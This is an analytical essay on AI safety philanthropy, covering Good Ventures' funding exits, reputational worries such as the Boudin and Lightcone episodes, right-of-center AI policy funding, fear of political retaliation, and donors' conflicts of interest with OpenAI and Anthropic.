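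Chesa Boudin won election as San Francisco's district attorney in 2019 on a promise to jail fewer people, and voters recalled him in June 2022. Moskovitz wrote that he and Cari Tuna were "known (and largely reviled) locally" for supporting Boudin, though he had not voted for Boudin or in the recall. He said their only connection to Boudin was a 2019 grant, for "totally unrelated work", to a group that supported Boudin in later years. The couple's public statement explaining this helped only a little.

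Moskovitz did not name the group, but it was probably Real Justice PAC, a political committee that tries to elect reform-minded prosecutors. Open Philanthropy's *Real Justice PAC* lists four grants to the committee in 2018 and 2019, totaling $2 million. The last grant, made in 2019, was $750,000, and Open Philanthropy said it went into an account that the committee could use only outside California. In 2022 the committee sponsored a campaign against Boudin's recall, as Schoffstall (2022) reported for Fox News in *Group bankrolled by Netflix CEO's wife*.

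If this was the group, Moskovitz has a good case that the $750,000 did not pay for Boudin's defense. But "totally unrelated" is an overstatement, because the committee existed to elect prosecutors with views like Boudin's. Fox News' *Facebook co-founder's wife spent $650G on Shaun King's PAC* also reported that Tuna was the committee's top contributor in its early days, giving over $650,000 while everyone else combined gave $400,000.

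A later account exaggerated the connection. LittleSis' *Chesa Boudin*, an entry in a database of political connections, lists Real Justice PAC among Boudin's donors and says it was "founded by" Tuna and Moskovitz. Schoffstall's article, however, names the activist Shaun King as a co-founder. Anyone who relied on the database would think the couple had created a group that backed Boudin, when at least some of their money could not legally be spent in his state.

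Critics can blame a funder for things only loosely connected to its grants. Capital Research Center's *Dustin Moskovitz* (2022), a hostile article from a conservative research group, held Moskovitz responsible for rising crime because his network had funded nearly 200 organizations working on criminal justice. It criticized one $1 million grant to an arts company partly because the company's owner had a child with a well-known activist. The network had also given almost $1 million to the foundation behind CPAC, a big annual conference of American conservatives, but the article treated this as suspicious rather than giving him credit for it.

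### Why an endowment would not have helped

One participant in the 2024 discussion suggested that Good Ventures could make a single large donation to a legally independent organization and let it choose the grants. If the organization funded something embarrassing, the donors could say they had no control over the decision.

Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him, "politely and quite correctly", that it was naive to expect critics to accept the excuse. He concluded that people hold donors responsible for whatever follows from their decisions, no matter who makes the choices in between, and gave the Boudin affair as his example.

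His own philanthropy had already run a similar experiment. In 2021 Open Philanthropy's criminal justice program became an independent organization, Just Impact, with $50 million to start. Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* called this "a valuable experiment" and expressed hope that the new body would attract other donors. In October 2022 the Capital Research Center still called Just Impact Moskovitz's "shiniest new toy". This is what his team had predicted, though it is only one unfriendly article, from about a year after the split. Critics might well lose interest in the connection after ten years and several new donors.

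Oliver Habryka agreed that critics would still blame Good Ventures for whatever an endowment paid for. He had wanted one for a different reason, to give the field another independent funder, but he thought that by 2024 it was too late. He also warned that people lose trust in donors who hide their support for things behind intermediaries. Moskovitz said he might come back to the idea in some years if it proved impossible to find enough other donors.

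An endowment would have done little to address the donor's other objections. Its trustees could still have embarrassed the field, and if they had paid for a speaker he loathed, they would still have been using his money.

### FTX and Wytham Abbey

Moskovitz had also seen people blame one donor for the actions of another, even when the two shared no money. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was probably the best-known supporter of effective altruism when the exchange collapsed, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Bankman-Fried's foundation was entirely separate from Good Ventures, but Moskovitz found that outsiders still saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's worldview".

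Another participant thought the damage had begun before FTX collapsed. FTX had quickly funded projects that looked bad, and in this participant's view were bad, and those projects had made Open Philanthropy look bad too. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy was partly to blame because it could have done more to prevent the disaster or limit the fallout. He also argued that the people who had done most to protect the field's reputation afterwards were now losing their funding.

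Wytham Abbey caused a more ordinary embarrassment. In 2022, an effective altruism charity used a grant from Open Philanthropy to buy this manor house near Oxford for about £15 million as a conference venue. Many people found the purchase hard to reconcile with a movement that asks how to do the most good with each pound. The house was up for sale by June 2024. The notes to *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* link to a statement by Alexander Berger that he regretted the grant.

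One participant pointed out that the purchase of a conference venue looked bad because it seemed inconsistent with the movement's values, not because it was weird. Avoiding only unusual research would not have protected a donor from this problem, since a conference venue is an ordinary thing to buy.

### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is behind LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum (where researchers post technical work), and the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how advanced AI might arrive, according to Habryka's *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (2025). It also runs Lighthaven, a conference venue in a former hotel that Lightcone repaired and turned into a campus. Lighthaven hosted more than 35 programs and large events in a single year, at a cost to Lightcone of around $500,000, according to Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*.

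Open Philanthropy once supported Lightcone Infrastructure generously. It made a two-year grant in September 2022, which Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* lists as $4.5 million, though the site marks this record as having failed a source check. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) describes another $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work.

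Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw from Lightcone about a year before Good Ventures announced its exits. Habryka says Open Philanthropy cut funding for all of Lightcone's programs except LessWrong, and that this forced him to give up much of his work on Lightspeed Grants. The grant page gives no reason for the exit. The cut may have been an early sign of the donors' unease, or the staff may have preferred LessWrong to the other programs.

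In June 2024 Lightcone provided the venue, Lighthaven, for Manifest, a conference about prediction markets organized by the forecasting company Manifold. Critics objected that some speakers held racist views. One participant in the Good Ventures discussion guessed that Moskovitz was thinking of Richard Hanania, a writer who had published racist articles under a pseudonym years earlier and later disowned them. The participant thought it unfair to blame the rationality community for him, since Manifest was hardly more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one.

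Moskovitz replied that rationalists "actively" made room for such people, even in spaces where they were guests. He blamed their habit of "decoupling", which means judging an idea separately from its associations and its author's other beliefs. He called a forum post from the week before, probably about Manifest, a "stark example". He wrote that he could not control the norms that effective altruists chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

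Manifest cannot have been the only cause of the exits, since the strain Moskovitz described had built up over a long time. But the conference was an example of what he objected to, and it took place while the argument was going on. The 2023 grant for LessWrong was also meant to last two years, so he could reasonably feel he was still supporting the organization that owned the venue.

Good Ventures then closed the door completely. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding* quotes Habryka's explanation to donors that Good Ventures would not accept future recommendations to fund Lightcone. Two of its three biggest funders had now gone. Habryka believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was very much worth funding. He was asking for money when he wrote this, but the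 2023 grant suggests that at least some of them had thought so not long before. (Who replaced the money is a later subject.)

### Low risk and obviously low risk

Habryka complained that grants now had to be *obviously* low in risk, not just low. This is easiest to understand for a venue like Lighthaven. If each event there has a 1 percent chance of causing a scandal, the chance of at least one scandal over 35 events is about 30 percent. A program officer who knew the place might still think that acceptable, but would have to persuade donors who had little time to listen and who would remember Manifest.

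The claim is hard to check because it concerns conversations inside Open Philanthropy. Berger's public warning of a higher bar is similar but doesn't go as far. The podcast's hosts read out Open Philanthropy's written response at the end of the episode.

One commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* inferred that Open Philanthropy could not evaluate grants properly and had settled for things that looked like evaluation. Another objected that, by Habryka's own account, the staff would make good grants if Good Ventures let them. Habryka replied that this was not his view. He thought the constraints from Good Ventures were big, but that Open Philanthropy's overall effect was bad even without them, though he was much less confident of this second point.

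### Was it really a moral objection?

A commenter who admitted knowing little of the background thought most people had misread the dispute. The commenter believed Moskovitz cut ties with Lightcone and the rationalists mainly because he thought some of their conduct was racist and therefore wrong, with his reputation only a secondary concern. In the commenter's view, everyone kept talking about image because critics could quickly object that something would put people off, without arguing endlessly about what counts as racism. The other side could then reply that it cares about truth while its critics care about appearances.

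This is a guess about Moskovitz's motives, and he did not describe his reasons in those terms in the discussion. But it is a better explanation than concern about publicity for why he would give up on the rationality community even if funding it did good. When he complained that he had paid for the platform of somebody he loathed, he didn't mention whether anyone else knew. In his essay *The long journey to doing good better*, he calls utilitarianism "an intellectual North Star" but says duties have to shape how people follow it.

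Habryka's defense of his community mostly missed this objection. He said that rationalists were very selective about whom they respected, and that being willing to consider a person's views on one topic despite their views on another did not mean welcoming everybody. He also argued that if Moskovitz was right about the community's faults, they would show up as a lack of impact, so Good Ventures should judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk. That argument might persuade a donor who was worried about results, but not one who thinks it is wrong to fund something however well it works.

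Another participant suggested that Moskovitz simply did not want to keep funding things he did not endorse. Moskovitz answered that this was only part of the explanation. His doubts about insect welfare and digital minds research, for example, were about priorities and tactics.

The moral explanation therefore fits Lightcone much better than it fits the exits as a whole. It would also explain why the rationality community was not among the areas that Berger said Good Ventures was reopening in October 2025.

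Moskovitz's 2026 gift to MIRI makes his objection to "that community" harder to interpret. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, also founded LessWrong, and few organizations have deeper roots in the rationality community. MIRI's loud public campaign also made the gift a poor way to avoid attention. Moskovitz may have changed his mind, or his objection may always have been narrower than the phrase suggests, applying mainly to groups that gave a stage to people he found repellent.

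### Do fewer exposures mean fewer attacks?

Good Ventures may have cut the wrong areas even if its only goal was to protect its reputation. One participant noted that most hostile coverage concerned work Good Ventures was keeping. This person had searched for articles about the abandoned areas and found little except passing remarks about digital minds. Most of the criticism was about AI risk, FTX and billionaire philanthropy in general. Wytham Abbey was the only possible exception the participant could think of.

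Moskovitz replied that he came from "the 'less is less' school of PR". This approach makes sense if the number of attacks depends on the number of targets. Suppose a donor works in 20 areas and each produces one damaging story every five years, or four stories a year across all areas. Dropping four areas would cut that to 3.2. But if hostile journalists want to write four stories a year about a technology billionaire whatever he funds, dropping areas will change the subjects of the stories without reducing their number.

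The Boudin affair supports Moskovitz's position, because a particular gift brought him hostility he would otherwise have avoided. But most of the coverage of effective altruism was about subjects too important to him to drop, which supports his critics. A donor can also sensibly leave an area before a bad story appears, in which case past coverage is little evidence of whether the decision was right.

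Withdrawing funding doesn't always end a funder's association with a grantee. One participant observed that news articles kept describing Lighthaven as an effective altruist venue whether or not Open Philanthropy paid for it.

Habryka thought Moskovitz was wrong to believe that he had to defend every grant. He argued that people tolerate billionaires who spend fortunes on yachts without explaining themselves, so they would also tolerate some unexplained donations. This underestimates the problem because, unlike a yacht, a donation can look like an attempt to influence politics, such as who runs the district attorney's office. Habryka's stronger argument was that Moskovitz would probably make his own life more unpleasant overall by visibly giving in to threats to his reputation. Critics who find that pressure works have a reason to apply more of it, though Habryka had no example of this happening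 to Good Ventures.

He also argued that the cuts would reduce support for the field. In his view, strange and neglected questions had helped attract three of its most important independent donors: Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur. He credited places like LessWrong, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute with persuading them that the work mattered, and thought that fewer such people would support the field if these places declined.

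Moskovitz had the opposite impression. He had watched the movement become "less and less appealing to other funders" as his giving spread into more areas, and he believed the two were connected. He thought a different approach could have built a much larger coalition. He also suggested, drily, that Habryka might treat the episode as evidence of how attractive his ideas were to the people he needed.

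Nobody can count the donors who stayed away, although Habryka could name the donors he had. Other donors have since supplied a somewhat larger share of Coefficient Giving's money, as Moskovitz hoped, but AI also became far more capable and prominent over the same period, which alone could have attracted them.

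## Party politics and fear of retaliation

A funder may turn down a policy group because it dislikes the group's politics. It may like the work but worry that its funding would make policymakers less willing to meet with the group. Or it may fear that officials will punish it for the grant. People call all three reasons "politics", but a rejected group needs to know which one applies. The group can look for a different donor in the first two cases, but other donors may be just as afraid of retaliation.

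### Conservative AI policy work

By late 2024, Oliver Habryka was saying that Open Philanthropy would not fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He inferred this from things he had heard. He blamed Dustin Moskovitz, who was active in the Democratic Party and, Habryka thought, did not want to be associated with anything conservative. Habryka added that many of the program staff would have loved to fund more right-of-center work.

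Habryka expected this to do more damage than leaving conservative groups without money. Organizations would avoid working with Republicans for fear of losing all their funding, and the field's largest donor would in effect be paying the field to become partisan.

One reader objected that Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon fellowship, which places technology experts in both Democratic and Republican offices. Habryka agreed that explicitly bipartisan work could get funding, and he restated his claim. He thought Horizon's funding might be in danger if a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly thanked it, but not if the fellow became a prominent Democrat. He also thought Horizon benefited from being discreet, and that an outspoken group with the same mission would have had a harder time. These are predictions, and he gave no example of a grantee that had lost funding this way.

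Another participant tried to check the claim by giving an AI model the list of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and asking it to find any right-of-center policy work. The model found none. Somebody then suggested asking for left-leaning grants, and the model's examples included housing, animal advocacy and global health, which are not closely tied to the Democratic Party. A funder that mostly avoids party politics would have a similar list, so this is weak evidence of a bias against conservatives.

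Some of Open Philanthropy's grants were counterexamples. It had made three grants for immigration policy to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots. In 2021 it had supported criminal justice work at the group that runs the conservative conference CPAC, and it had funded a Norwegian think tank to discuss foreign aid with conservative lawmakers. Habryka dismissed the Norwegian example because he was talking about American polarization. The others show that Open Philanthropy had no blanket objection to groups outside the left, but none of them concerned AI.

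The best evidence comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking. In November 2024 he wrote that nearly all the American policy work his team funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. But most people in the field were left of center and had left-leaning contacts, so he considered work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected". He said his team regularly recommended such work to "several funders".

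A reader asked why this sentence didn't mention Good Ventures. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for *some* kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, and that Good Ventures was far from averse to anything slightly conservative. It funded plenty of work that involved Republicans, and he expected it to fund more now that they had won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

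Muehlhauser had heard about the restriction from the donors, while Habryka had pieced his account together from conversations, so Muehlhauser's account of what the restriction covered is more reliable. But Habryka was right that a restriction existed, and readers learned of it only because somebody noticed an omission.

The donors' motive is less clear. One participant had no problem with Good Ventures refusing conservative projects whose ideas it thought were bad, but would find it "a lot dodgier" if Moskovitz refused good projects to keep his influence among Democrats. Moskovitz did list political influence among the things he had too little of, although he wasn't talking about conservative groups. Refusing good projects to keep influence need not be selfish, since a donor might be able to use influence in one party to get better AI laws, and could lose it by funding the other side. But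 this reason applies only to that donor, and the work still needs funding from someone else.

### Too few proposals, or too few people asking?

Muehlhauser thought the restriction should make little practical difference. He said "millions (maybe tens of millions)" of dollars were available for right-of-center work on catastrophic risks from AI, but his team had found only a few projects that met its funding bar. He encouraged anyone who wanted to start such a group to apply.

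Habryka replied that the other donors turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so losing Good Ventures still meant losing a lot of money. He said founders would see this and have a strong reason not to work with the right. Muehlhauser had also said that the other donors declined most recommendations, but added that the projects often got funded anyway.

Muehlhauser and Habryka could both be right, depending on how many donors a project needs. Suppose four other donors consider a project, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of funding it. The chance that at least one accepts is 76 percent, but a larger organization that needs money from two of them has only a 35 percent chance of getting it. Real donors talk to each other and share tastes, so both figures are too high. Someone planning a small conservative project could reasonably have trusted Muehlhauser's assurance,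 while someone planning a think tank with 20 employees had more reason to listen to Habryka.

Habryka knew of one or two conservative projects that had eventually found funding, and said Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them. Muehlhauser guessed that his staff had thought those proposals weak despite their being right of center, which he counted in their favor. Neither man named the projects. Settling the argument would require finding people who considered starting a conservative AI group and gave up because of Good Ventures, and nobody seems to have looked for them. The restriction plausibly deterred founders, but the evidence doesn't show that it did.

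More money has since become available. Good Ventures said in October 2025 that it would consider a wider range of this work. In July 2026 Public First Action, an advocacy group, announced a $15 million project to persuade Republicans and conservatives to support AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026). That project is about as large as the total amount Muehlhauser described. But AI had become a much bigger political issue by then, so the project doesn't show how many good conservative proposals a funder more open to them could have found in 2024.

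### When the funder's name is a handicap

Muehlhauser gave another political reason for declining to fund good work. He said some organizations could achieve more with little or no Good Ventures money, and that local funders were more appropriate for some kinds of policy groups outside the United States.

He didn't elaborate, but a think tank in Brussels or Delhi that proposes rules for AI companies would presumably have to explain why an American technology billionaire pays its salaries. Some American politicians are suspicious of foreign money too. *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 two House Republicans accused the Chinese Communist Party of using American nonprofits to stir up opposition to data centers.

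Open Philanthropy's name became a problem in Washington too. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of the Horizon fellowship. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. By the time of the article, more than a dozen AI fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, one Democrat and two Republicans, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

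Outside groups may legally pay such salaries, and others do. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the money's source.

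Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organization had played no active part in choosing, training or placing Horizon's fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. That made the denials less convincing, though it doesn't prove that applicants were screened for their beliefs, because the same document welcomed ideological diversity and said candidates need not share any particular worldview.

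The publicity seems to have embarrassed some congressional offices, but there is no sign that Horizon lost access. In the article, the office of Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would not say whether its fellow was helping with the senator's plan to license AI companies. The office of Todd Young, a Republican, played down its fellow's role in AI policy. But the Senate Commerce Committee had hired its fellow full-time, and none of the offices quoted said it would send a fellow away. A year later, Muehlhauser was still citing Horizon's fellows as people who regularly dealt with Republicans.

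Critics on the left and the right disliked the same grants for different reasons. The main critics in Politico's coverage were researchers such as Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They feared that talk of catastrophe would distract Congress from biased and unreliable systems already in use, and would benefit the big AI companies. Fortune (2023) summarized the story as one of covert influence by an organization with ties to those companies.

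Conservative outlets used the same facts to describe a liberal plot, though an earlier newspaper report had made the grant look too friendly to industry. The Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organization in the first sentence of its article. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* linked Horizon with RAND, a research institute that had received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told colleagues that its analyses informed President Biden's AI policy.

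Instead of refusing, a funder in this position can provide a smaller share of the organization's funding. A group with ten donors can survive if one of them is unpopular. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University would have found it hard to distance itself from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million in two grants, almost all of its funding. The funder can also be open about the grant from the start, as Skaggs wanted, though this won't satisfy people who object to the funder itself. Hiding behind an intermediary is probably the worst choice, because public attention then turns to the intermediary.

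The problem has since spread beyond policy groups. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) questions the independence of organizations that warn of AI's dangers. Those organizations need readers to believe they reached their conclusions on their own, so a donor with a well-known position on AI can hurt their credibility even if it never tries to influence their work.

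### A party label for AI safety

AI safety had support in both parties in 2023. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, joined Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, in proposing licenses for advanced AI. Mitt Romney, another Republican senator, said that testimony about AI's dangers "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

Habryka thought quiet policy work had helped make AI safety partisan. He suspected that Biden's executive order on AI, parts of which he admired, had made the parties more divided by mixing extinction risk with shorter-term issues they already argued about. He was least confident of this part of his argument. If he was right, funders had been worrying about the wrong grantees, because the professional, well-connected ones had done more to make AI safety partisan than any outspoken campaigner.

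By 2026, senior Republicans were treating AI safety as their opponents' idea. Grants are not the only possible explanation. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, point to the administration's fear of losing ground to China and the stock market's dependence on AI companies. They also cite a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left, a leaning that made the movement a convenient target. More money for conservative groups might have softened the hostility, but it could not have removed those motives.

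### The fear of punishment

In the 2024 discussion of the exits, Moskovitz mentioned his "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work". He called this work a stressful side hustle that he had hoped would not recur. He didn't say that fear of retribution had led him to refuse any AI grant. But he also described his capacity for stress as limited, and a donor who uses much of that capacity on elections may have less patience for a controversial AI group.

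US tax law bars charitable foundations from supporting candidates and tightly limits their lobbying, so donors fund political work with their own money or through separate bodies such as the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which InfluenceWatch lists as Open Philanthropy's political arm. This legal separation does not stop an official from targeting a donor's charities in retaliation for the donor's politics.

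A large donor also has more to lose. As a hypothetical example, suppose a $1 million grant raises the chance of a federal investigation by a tenth of a percentage point, and an investigation would waste a tenth of what the donor gives in a year. The expected cost is $100,000, or a tenth of the grant, for a donor who gives $1 billion a year, and $1,000 for one who gives $10 million. If the grant instead raises the chance by a full percentage point, the larger donor's expected cost is $1 million, as much as the grant itself. Large funders may therefore have more reason than small ones to refuse a politically risky grant, even though they can more easily afford it.

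Attacks on AI safety funders became much more open in November 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed that a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had produced public distrust of AI. According to Fortune (2025), he named Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX among the people behind it. A few rich donors do pay for most AI safety work, but FTX had collapsed three years earlier, and the public's distrust did not depend on a plot. After the administration had spent some time attacking effective altruism, a poll found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and Nolan and Forlini thought anti-AI feeling had grown.

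In September 2026, after leading figures in AI called for slower development, Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Sacks repeated his charge, as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). On the same day, Fox News published Mizell's *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (2026), which called Moskovitz a Democratic megadonor and highlighted Coefficient Giving's plans to spend $1 billion on AI. The article shows why Moskovitz could not have kept his election giving separate from his AI giving, however carefully he chose his grants.

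All this was only talk, but the federal government was meanwhile using or threatening to use its legal powers against other nonprofits. A group of senators described much of this in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), and Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) relayed a later *New York Times* report.

| Date | Action | Stated or reported targets | Source |
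|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Trump directs the tax agency (IRS) and others to pursue financial networks | "Antifa" and domestic terrorists | Senators' letter |
| December 2025 | The attorney general orders law enforcement to map financial sponsors | "Antifa-aligned extremists" | Senators' letter |
| August 2026 | Treasury officials reportedly plan to revoke tax exemptions | Open Society Foundations, Southern Poverty Law Center and others | Senators' letter |
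| September 2026 | House Republicans urge the IRS to investigate | China-linked funding of opposition to data centers | Nomani and Mizell |
| November 2026 | The IRS has reportedly begun at least four criminal investigations | Left-wing groups, not identified | Political Wire |

None of the organizations named here is a major AI safety funder. The four IRS investigations could concern almost any group on the left, because the pages of the memo that the *Times* saw didn't identify the subjects. The senators pointed out that federal law forbids senior officials from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, and that a willful violation carries up to five years in prison. A foundation's lawyers would find that law useful, but they would also know that officials had reportedly gone ahead with their plans anyway.

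AI companies can also apply pressure. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode and the Midas Project, and asked about their funding. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was involved, while its critics called the subpoenas intimidation. Either way, a donor who values privacy now has to consider that a grant to a company's critics may end up in that company's court case. Donors are also getting easier to identify. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of the field, published a map of the field's funding in October 2026.

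### Have funders changed their grants?

Official pressure can change what people fund. In 2026 major giving platforms suspended donations to the Southern Poverty Law Center, apparently in deference to the Justice Department. Rush, Marks and Schulkin criticized the decision in *If Federal Courts Don’t Trust Trump’s DOJ, Should Civil Rights Funders?* (2026).

No AI safety funder has made a comparable admission on the public record, and their visible giving mostly does not look like an effort to avoid political attention. Coefficient Giving sharply increased its AI safety grants in 2026, and Moskovitz made his gift to MIRI within months of Sacks's first attack on him.

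Total spending is a poor test of whether a funder fears retaliation, because a nervous funder could move money from policy groups to laboratories while its total kept rising. Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance two months after Sacks's charge, but it gave a different reason and expected its governance giving to grow. These facts don't rule out a political motive, but they provide no real evidence for one.

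Fear of retaliation may also explain the decision to consider more conservative work. The decision came within weeks of Trump's September 2025 order, and a foundation that funds both sides is harder to portray as an arm of the Democratic Party. Alexander Berger didn't explain the change. Muehlhauser had been arguing for such work since before Trump returned to office, so the program staff had their own reasons to want it.

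Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress, and gain the power to subpoena, on January 3, 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. House Republicans will then find it much harder to investigate anyone's grants, although the IRS and the Justice Department will still answer to Trump. Democratic leaders have promised their own inquiries, including one into the chipmaker Nvidia and its dealings with the Commerce Department. If they go on to investigate companies that build AI models, funders with ties to those companies may have to answer questions from Democrats, whom Moskovitz has supported for years.

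## Conflicts of interest with AI companies and grantees

The people who first worried about advanced AI, those who funded research on it and those who built it were often friends, housemates or spouses. Funders therefore have many conflicts of interest, meaning personal, financial or institutional ties that could bias a funding decision or appear to.

Suppose a small nonprofit wants $2 million to check Anthropic's claims about the safety of its models. The program officer who knows the subject best is married to an Anthropic engineer and steps aside. If no colleague has the time or expertise to take over, the application fails even though nobody objected to it. If a colleague takes over, but the nonprofit's director is an old friend of many of the staff, a cautious manager may refuse the grant because it would look like favoritism. The nonprofit may also decide not to apply, because readers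 will give its findings little weight if they think the funder is friendly with Anthropic. And if the donor owns Anthropic shares and rejects the application, people will suspect him of protecting his investment.

Only a donor protecting his shares would be acting corruptly. The other outcomes come from honest attempts to avoid bias, but they leave the nonprofit just as short of money.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy acknowledged that some applicants avoid funders with conflicts of interest. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, reportedly avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a while for this reason, though it had accepted some in 2022.

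Ties can also make a grant more likely, because program officers hear about their friends' projects early and know whom they can trust. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that such ties have turned effective altruism into "a playground and safety net" for its own members. Its main evidence is that Coefficient Giving spent nearly $490 million on long-term and existential risks in 2025, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million on global health and development. This shows which causes the funder prefers, but not that it favors friends over strangers with equally good proposals. Outsiders could check for that favoritism only if they knew who had been turned down.

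### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Ties do seem to have helped OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it had recommended a grant of $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement.

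At the end of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a leading AI lab and had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates, largely on the views of its technical advisers. The disclosure makes this look awkward, because at least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. The page doesn't say whether they gave an opinion on which labs to consider. It lists the existing informal relationships between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI as an advantage because they would make communication easier.

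The advisers' friends may still have been right about OpenAI's importance. Open Philanthropy predicted that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would fairly likely be "an extraordinarily important organization", and few people would now dispute its importance. But an accurate forecast doesn't show that the grant made OpenAI safer.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was 60 times as large as the $500,000 it had given MIRI the year before. Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the sum meant little to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have wanted something else, probably the endorsement of a respected safety funder. An account in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* also says that OpenAI wasn't desperate for the money, but it describes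 the offer from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a friendly invitation to join in, with no pressure to accept.

It is hard to tell what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board. One commenter in the same discussion credits him with getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but concedes that a single director's influence is difficult to prove. He served until 2021, so for about four years he had a conflict of interest, even if no one ever lost a grant because of it. He approved AI safety grants while owing a legal duty to OpenAI, which applicants might want to criticize.

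### Karnofsky, Moskovitz and Anthropic

The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Daniela Amodei became its president. Karnofsky, by then her husband, has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

*Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. He worked on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models, and later led a major revision of it. He is not on the board of the company that employs Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, but he worked alongside its chief executive, Alexander Berger, for years and, as a former boss, could still influence opinions there.

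Some donors have themselves invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz invested in it. So did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures, which still invests in companies as well as making grants, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. An applicant who wants to avoid Anthropic's early investors therefore has to rule out three of the field's established funders.

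A donor who owns Anthropic shares himself gets richer when the company does well. If he moves them into a charity, he no longer gains personally, but he still has a reason to want the company to succeed, because the charity has more to give away when the share price rises. The distinction matters less for Moskovitz, who plans to give away most of his fortune anyway. In either case, a program officer who recommends a grant to one of Anthropic's harshest critics knows that the donor invested in the company.

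Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, which could create new conflicts. In October 2026 it promised to donate any equity it receives from these investments to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The stated purpose was to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent". By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a stake in the companies it funds.

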